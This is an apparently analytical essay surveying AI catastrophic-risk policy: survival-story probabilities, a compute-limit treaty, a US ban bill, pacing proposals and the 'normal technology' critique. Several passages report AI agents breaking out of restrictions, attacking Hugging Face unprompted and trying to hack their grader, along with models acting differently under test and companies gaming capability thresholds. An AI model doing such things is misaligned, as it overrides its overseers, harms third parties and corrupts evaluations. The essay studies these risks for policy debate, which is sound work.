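The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne put pressure on people who are confident that humanity will be fine. They start by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then ask what could prevent it. Vredenburgh, in a reply to them, names their four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: some scientific obstacle keeps AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
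- Cultural plateau: people could build such systems, but they ban them.
- Alignment: people build them, but the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Perfect safety: the systems have dangerous goals, but people always detect the danger and stop them.

On this model, catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail, so one multiplies the chances of failure:

P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(safety measures fail)

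The numbers below are only illustrations, one set for an optimist and one for a pessimist.

| Story | Optimist's chance that it fails | Pessimist's chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 80% | 95% |
| Cultural plateau | 70% | 90% |
| Alignment | 20% | 80% |
| Perfect safety | 30% | 90% |
| All four | 3.4% | 62% |

The optimist thinks that alignment will probably work, and that if it doesn't, the safety measures probably will, but still ends up with about a one in thirty chance of catastrophe. Someone equally confident in all four survival stories would have to give each at least a 68% chance of success to bring the total below 1%. A person who puts the danger at one in a million must be nearly certain of at least one story, and it is fair to ask them which one. If they know a fifth way to survive, they can add another factor and lower the result.

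The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance that a story fails *given that the ones above it have already failed*. People who estimate each story separately and then multiply are assuming that the failures are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inner workings of powerful AI are hard to understand. If they are, alignment and safety measures each fail 90% of the time, and if they aren't, each fails 10% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance of failing overall. Multiplying those chances gives a 25% chance that both fail, but the true figure is 41% (half of 81% plus half of 1%).

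A frightening failure of safety measures might persuade governments to ban advanced AI in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection. Vredenburgh agrees, but she sees an ethical problem, because an official who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to prompt a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive.

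Her main objection is that the model leaves out dangers that accumulate, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks. Vredenburgh's banks before the financial crisis are an example. A decisive risk, by contrast, is the risk of a sudden, large-scale event, such as a deliberate nuclear war. The four stories work well for decisive risks. But even if AI reached a technical plateau tomorrow, companies, armies and governments could go on building today's systems into everything they do, and society could still become dangerously fragile.

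If she is right, multiplying the probabilities that each of the four stories fails underestimates the risk, because it omits catastrophes that happen even when one of the stories comes true. Her objection also implies that a ban on superintelligence would achieve less, because people could still make themselves dependent on the AI they already have.

### What a ban would contain

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train AI models. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The limit is strict enough that nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using the model itself.

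To check that nobody cheats, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, spies and whistleblowers. Owners could keep chips outside monitored facilities only in groups no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to do this faster in secret would have to hide many more chips.

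The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters say is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level anyone would be monitoring. A limit on computing alone would therefore stop working fairly soon. The drafters think the research restrictions would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, whose work governments could check partly through interviews.

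The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft put the burden of proof on anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization. The coalition would assume they were trying to build superintelligence.

The halt could last for decades. Its proponents suggest lifting it after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, the task of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse, and have reached a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

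In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a partly similar proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing a system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

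In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, but gives it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. A British bill has a similar aim, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, has a slightly misleading name. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower standard than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and some existing systems arguably meet it.

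The act would also ban building, possessing or funding any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason magazine objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate such research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists deceiving humans as another trait, which alone could cover most chatbots.

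Reason is right about the wording. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but the clause on precursors makes no obvious exception for a useful product that can deceive. He has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs better AI. Better drafting won't remove the difficulty entirely, though. A ban has to apply well before superintelligence to leave a margin for error. If the frontier is already close to superintelligence, any such ban will cover existing systems, as the treaty's training limit does.

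Marcus, who is open to a temporary pause, opposes the act because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. He prefers Aguirre's wording, which gives companies a standard to meet and so a reason to work on safety. A ban that only Congress can lift differs from "stop until safety is shown", since a company that did show safety would still need Congress to vote to lift the ban.

### Whether anyone could show that superintelligence is safe

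According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compares superintelligence to a new drug, which its maker must prove safe and effective before selling. The comparison is fair in placing the burden of proof on the developer, but it is less helpful in showing how to meet that burden. A drug company can try its product on a few dozen volunteers and stop if they fall ill, whereas nobody knows how to run a small trial of a superintelligence.

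Scher and colleagues ask for years of successful alignment work, which would presumably involve weaker systems. Yet they also argue that the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct. If so, even a perfect record with weaker systems would not show that more powerful ones are safe, and the ban might never end. Their best answer is probably a theory of how AI systems acquire goals. It could justify confidence in a system nobody had yet built, much as understanding why bridges stand up helps engineers trust a new design. No such theory exists, which someone who wants to stop would see as a reason to wait and a critic would see as a sign that the ban would be permanent.

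"Broad scientific consensus" is also a demanding standard for a field that could not agree on a six-month pause. The statement doesn't specify whether there would be a consensus if a tenth of researchers still objected, or who would decide.

The act and the treaty do name authorities to judge safety. The act gives the job to the new department, advised by a board of experts. The treaty gives it to a technical body, subject to vetoes by the US and China. These two rivals are unlikely to approve a dangerous system out of carelessness, but they may also refuse a safe one for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues reject ordinary licensing partly because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do, and a body that certified superintelligence would have the same weakness. A defender can answer that finding a flaw in a safety argument is easier than writing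 a good one, and that an authority in doubt can refuse approval.

### Dangers that a ban could create

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports opponents' claim that a ban would be unenforceable and would drive research underground or towards less trustworthy governments. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The objection is weaker against a treaty with inspections, at least while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might miss a secret state project, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

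Enforcement could be dangerous too. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "other means". The draft's commentary compares a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange and says members must treat it accordingly. A government that took this literally might start a war over a data centre whose purpose it had misjudged. Whether that risk is worth running depends on how likely catastrophe is without the treaty, and so on the disputed 10% figure.

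A regime that tracks chips and interviews researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by keeping the inspectors' authority narrow and sharing it among several countries. That reply is reasonable as long as the shared controls last, and they may need to last for decades.

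The treaty would also leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI. A country that broke the agreement might therefore build a dangerous system before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more of warning, but it would cost much more, and the authors decided against it.

Scher and colleagues argue against the less drastic option of preparing for a halt and calling it only when danger signs appear, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. They add that once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring, and that every year of delay leaves more chips to find. But Scher and colleagues also admit that no government is ready to sign an agreement to halt, and they suggest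 starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages.

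## The case for slowing down and acting in steps

Scher and colleagues would accept transparency rules as the first stage of a halt. Many people, now including the heads of several leading AI companies, want similar first stages but don't want them to lead to a halt. They favour measures that cost little, that a government can reverse, or that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability. They would tighten the rules as evidence comes in. Some also want pacing, a deliberate slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities.

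### What waiting is worth

The theory behind this position concerns option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked it out in 1974 for irreversible projects. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't undo the flooding. If officials expect to learn something useful in the meantime, leaving the valley alone is worth more than a plain comparison of costs and benefits suggests.

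Suppose a technology yields 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. Going ahead is worth −10 (90% of 100, minus 10% of 1,000). Suppose also that a delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology is safe. People would then build it only if it was safe, gaining 90, and would otherwise lose nothing, so waiting is worth 81 (90% of 90). At a 1% chance of danger, the two choices nearly tie, with going ahead worth 89 and waiting worth 89.1.

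| Choice | Value at a 10% chance of danger | Value at a 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | −10 | 89 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 81 | 89.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing and build anyway | −19 | 79.1 |
| Build a small version first | 71 | 88.1 |

Waiting is worth little if building the technology is the only way to learn whether it is dangerous. Someone who waits, learns nothing and then builds it loses a tenth of the benefit. Building a small version first preserves most of the value. The last row rests on three assumptions: the small version would take as long as the delay, would lose only 100 if the technology is dangerous, and would reveal whether the full version is safe. The third assumption is the doubtful one for AI.

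It also matters how much of the benefit is lost by waiting. If half were lost, someone who put the danger at 10% would still choose to wait, which would be worth 45 to them. Someone who put it at 1% would go ahead, because that would be worth 89 and waiting only 49.5. People whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold can therefore agree on a delay that loses little of the benefit and still disagree about one that loses a lot.

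Sunstein has turned this reasoning into a precautionary principle for irreversible harm. When regulators face a harm they could never undo and expect to learn more about it, they should give up something to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. Unlike maximin, the principle limits how much they should give up, because the loss can exceed the value of keeping those options. It also requires them to count irreversible harms from delay, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment.

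In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) writes that the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he says studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

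Whether Amodei is right depends on how well lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct, people may learn little about them during the delay. Recent experience gives Amodei some support, since AI agents have already misbehaved in serious ways while they were too weak to do much damage. But a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test, so researchers could draw the wrong conclusions from test results.

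### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment lets a government prepare for a danger early without imposing restrictions if the danger never appears. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) describe it as a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. A government might decide, for instance, that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer may not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Sceptics who think no model will reach that point can support the rule because they expect it never to apply.

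Such a rule needs a measurable trigger that comes early enough for the response to help. Dangerous abilities are hard to measure directly, so lawmakers have often used the cost or computing power of a model's training as a substitute, but these substitutes go out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek-R1 rivalled the best models, though its makers had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another one to correct the figure.

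Winter and Bullock would let a regulatory agency define which models a law covers, since it can revise the definition much faster than a legislature. They admit that this has drawbacks. Agencies answer to voters less directly than legislators do, and the fixed dollar amount in SB 1047 was probably meant to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them.

### Preparing to regulate

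Winter and Bullock's larger proposal, radical optionality, is that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, that this could happen within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it would take. They also assume that a technology this powerful will need some government oversight, and that officials will take years to learn how to provide it. A government that accepts these assumptions would need to start hiring before the risk is proven.

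Their concrete measures include these:

- Companies would report sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest, and independent auditors would later check both. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Congress would protect AI workers who report a serious danger to the government, even if nobody has broken a law. California's law on catastrophic risks protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks.
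- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, a legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding.
- The government would set standards for protecting model weights from theft and could require federal contractors to meet them.
- Agencies would keep a reserve corps of private experts to call on in an emergency.
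- Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it has decided on a federal policy to replace them.

These measures restrict almost nothing that a company wants to do, so they pass the test of imposing little burden. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on them, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. This is uncomfortably close to the argument that a tiny chance of preventing extinction can justify any expense. A 5% chance is far from tiny, but they don't specify how much the measures would help. The case for these measures doesn't depend on their argument, since a testing centre and a few hundred well-paid experts would cost a rich country very little.

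They also consider the worry that officials who have these powers will start seeing reasons to use them. They answer that most of the powers only gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies that hold them. They left out broader emergency powers because they believe the US Department of War has been misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, and they don't want to give governments more powers of that kind.

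A bigger weakness is that capacity prevents nothing until somebody decides to use it. By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time to do so. Anthropic had long supported transparency laws, partly because he believed that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage an AI system could do to computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for the government to regulate advanced models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block its release. He added that models might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

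### The calls of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts within two days.

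Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, Amodei then published a plan to keep building, so he and Coxon can't have disagreed mainly about the facts.

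The plan appeared on September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions. They had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the software that graded their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

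1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

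ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes measures of varying difficulty within the third step. Amodei thought it most feasible to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder for rival countries to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

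In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because he thought the recipe for powerful AI was simple, authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down, and nobody could enforce an agreement. His September reasons for slowing down concern the danger and do little to answer his point about enforcement. The plan avoids that problem by starting with a step that needs no one else's agreement and by asking for less than the slowdown he had dismissed. He still rejects a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

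Sam Altman endorsed the plan the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis also backed a slowdown. Altman wrote that with pacing, progress would remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. Days earlier, OpenAI had called for international methods of deciding when development should slow or stop (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

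Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would end open-source AI and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

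These critics have a point about motives, since a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. It would benefit Anthropic less if the rules were strictest for the most capable model. The use of evaluators, the only step that began immediately, also meant that Anthropic's conduct was scrutinized before anyone else's.

### What the companies have done

On September 29 President Trump, who had resisted a slowdown, signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make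 it binding.

Progress showed little sign of slowing that autumn. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which shows how much a slowdown would have to reduce the pace. The finding doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because a company can't redirect its research in eight weeks and most of the work behind those models came before his essay.

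On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said outside evaluators had begun work at the company. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and adds that the company would extend it if safety work was not far enough along. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

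The company has also set itself a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when models are built faster. If a company builds a new model every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI systems ever cut the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. However fast the systems became, the wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about 26 generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lower that limit to between four and six. The rule does not limit how much better each generation may be, so a company could still make a dangerous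 leap from one model to the next.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", though in September he had written of gaining a year or two. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh.

Anthropic has therefore begun the first of Amodei's three steps, and OpenAI has promised to follow. The companies have not agreed on a common limit on the rate of progress. Congress has not enacted the law Amodei proposed, which would also require risk assessments, testing and audits. The US and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no agreement on the pace of AI development.

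### Limits on capability

A different kind of limit would apply to what models can do, however fast they improve. Companies or governments would agree on a ceiling, and a company could pass it only after showing that its safeguards were adequate for the next level. The ceiling would then move up a step.

This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it would need a way to measure ability. OpenAI asked in September for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, as ABC News reported. One simple candidate for measuring ability in general is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the model gave the N words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

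(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate perplexity without judging the quality of an essay or deciding which tasks count as intelligent.

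However, perplexity would make a poor limit. An agent's ability to carry out a week of work depends on much more than guessing the next word. A company could also stay within the limit by slightly flattening its model's probabilities, which would worsen the perplexity score without changing the model's best guess at any word.

If the limit applied only to text prediction, companies would look for progress elsewhere, perhaps by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. That would be unfortunate, because such a model can learn to cheat to get the reward, much as OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader.

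Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models above a computing threshold, so it has the same weakness as SB 1047. As algorithms improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or let dangerous models go untested.

A regulator could make its rules harder to game by using several measures at once and changing some of them without notice. It could also set each trigger well below the level it considers dangerous, so that a little cheating would not take a model past that level. Both remedies would sometimes delay harmless models, so making the rules harder to evade would also make them more burdensome.

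### Who checks and who writes the rules

Outside evaluators can catch some of this cheating because they see how a company trains a model as well as the finished product. Anthropic publishes reports hundreds of pages long about its models, but Amodei says outside evaluators are needed because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops could look for what the reports leave out.

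Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation may not be independent. The company can choose whom to invite and can ask them to leave, so an evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to be tactful. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but bank supervisors have legal authority, and even that didn't prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Evaluators would be more independent if a public body chose them, a levy on the industry paid them, and the law protected their right to report what they find. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation, which would address part of the problem if the law didn't let companies choose the evaluators.

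Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few firms would write the rules for everyone. Large companies can afford evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than small ones. An agreement among the leaders to slow down also resembles rivals jointly limiting what they produce, which competition law normally forbids. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Winter and Bullock suggest a narrower exemption that would let companies share specified kinds of safety information.

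Choosing a yardstick is hard, which is another reason not to leave the rules to the companies. Each has a motive to favour yardsticks that suit its own products, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is doing so. A legislature could set the goal and let an agency choose the yardsticks, after hearing from small companies as well as large ones. The agency would need people who understand the technology well enough to notice when a company's advice is self-serving. Private employers can pay such people many times a government salary, and Winter and Bullock report that both the US and the EU are struggling to hire them.

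## The case for acting only on demonstrated harm

Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts now because they expect that governments will need strict rules later. Other people doubt that governments will ever need such rules. They want governments to restrict AI only in response to harms that have already happened or risks supported by solid evidence. Some expect AI to spread and cause trouble much as earlier technologies did. Others are deeply worried about AI but think that talk of extinction distracts from the fraud, discrimination and exploitation that AI already makes worse.

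### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to arrive over decades and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

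A new ability changes little, they argue, until somebody builds a product around it and organizations change how they work. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories. Progress is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't noticed.

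Narayanan and Kapoor expect this caution to catch dangerous systems as well as useless ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and say developers can use other AI to help test for it.

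Their main policy is resilience, which puts the primary defences where harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and would also help against an AI system that acted on its own.

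Advocates of acting only on demonstrated harm oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that as costs fall, governments would need ever harsher measures to restrict it. If everyone had to rely on a few approved models, a single flaw could also affect everyone, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

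In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose that a restriction should need more justification if it responds to harm that nobody has yet seen, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the foundation of online banking.

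*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks like the EU's suited older AI systems better than general-purpose language models, and recommends rules for specific applications. A regulator who examines a tool for reading X-rays knows what the tool is for and what a mistake would do to a patient. But rules for specific applications would not cover an AI agent that causes damage outside any regulated use.

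Liability, the duty to pay for damage one causes, could fill part of that gap. Narayanan and Kapoor think it suits AI better than precaution does, though they warn that it can discourage useful work and that causes are often hard to prove. Investigators can usually tell whether faulty brakes caused a crash, but researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A firm worth a trillion dollars could not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that cost a hundred trillion.

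The case is weakest where it infers safety from slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which could change with each new model. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, although it says some of Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be right.

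Resilience also requires a competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. They blame the government's difficulty in getting its many agencies to work together, and they would rather fix that than resort to emergency powers. That would be a good plan if the government could be fixed before the dangers arrived.

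They acknowledge that although most of their measures would help however AI develops, some, such as encouraging companies to publish powerful models, would make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting access would make a superintelligence easier to contain but would concentrate power in a few companies, and a government can't avoid this choice by compromising.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

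Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probability estimates that many calls for restriction depend on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction from similar cases, as when an insurer estimates risk from past crashes. People have suggested comparing extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether superintelligence is possible or controllable.

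Risks can also be estimated from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament the estimates of well-informed people differed by a factor of more than 100.

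One might still trust the judgement of people who have forecast other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this doesn't work for rare events. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always states it. The other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Suppose they forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster errs on only one event in a hundred, and the penalty each time is tiny. If *f* is the lowest figure that the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to show who is better is roughly

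- 1/*f*⁴ under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, or 100 million forecasts when *f* is 1%
- 1/*f*⁶ under the Brier score, which depends on the square of the error, or a trillion forecasts.

A good record on elections and wars is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, because no forecaster will ever make enough predictions to test that.

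They suspect that forecasters exaggerate, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes forecasters without limit if they call something impossible and it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a high figure. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should both report and act on about 0.5%, the average of the two.

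The argument is strong against treating a 10% chance of extinction as a measurement, and it weakens the case for a ban based on that figure. It counts equally against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that estimate has no past cases or theory behind it either.

They answer that the burden of proof is unequal. A liberal state, they argue, should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers first. This is a good rule for activities that endanger only the people who choose them, but it is less convincing when the danger falls on others. A town doesn't have to calculate the chance of a blast before it forbids a resident to keep a crate of unidentified explosives in the garage.

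Forecasts can still be useful for nearer questions. A Metaculus employee replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but object to forecasts of extinction.

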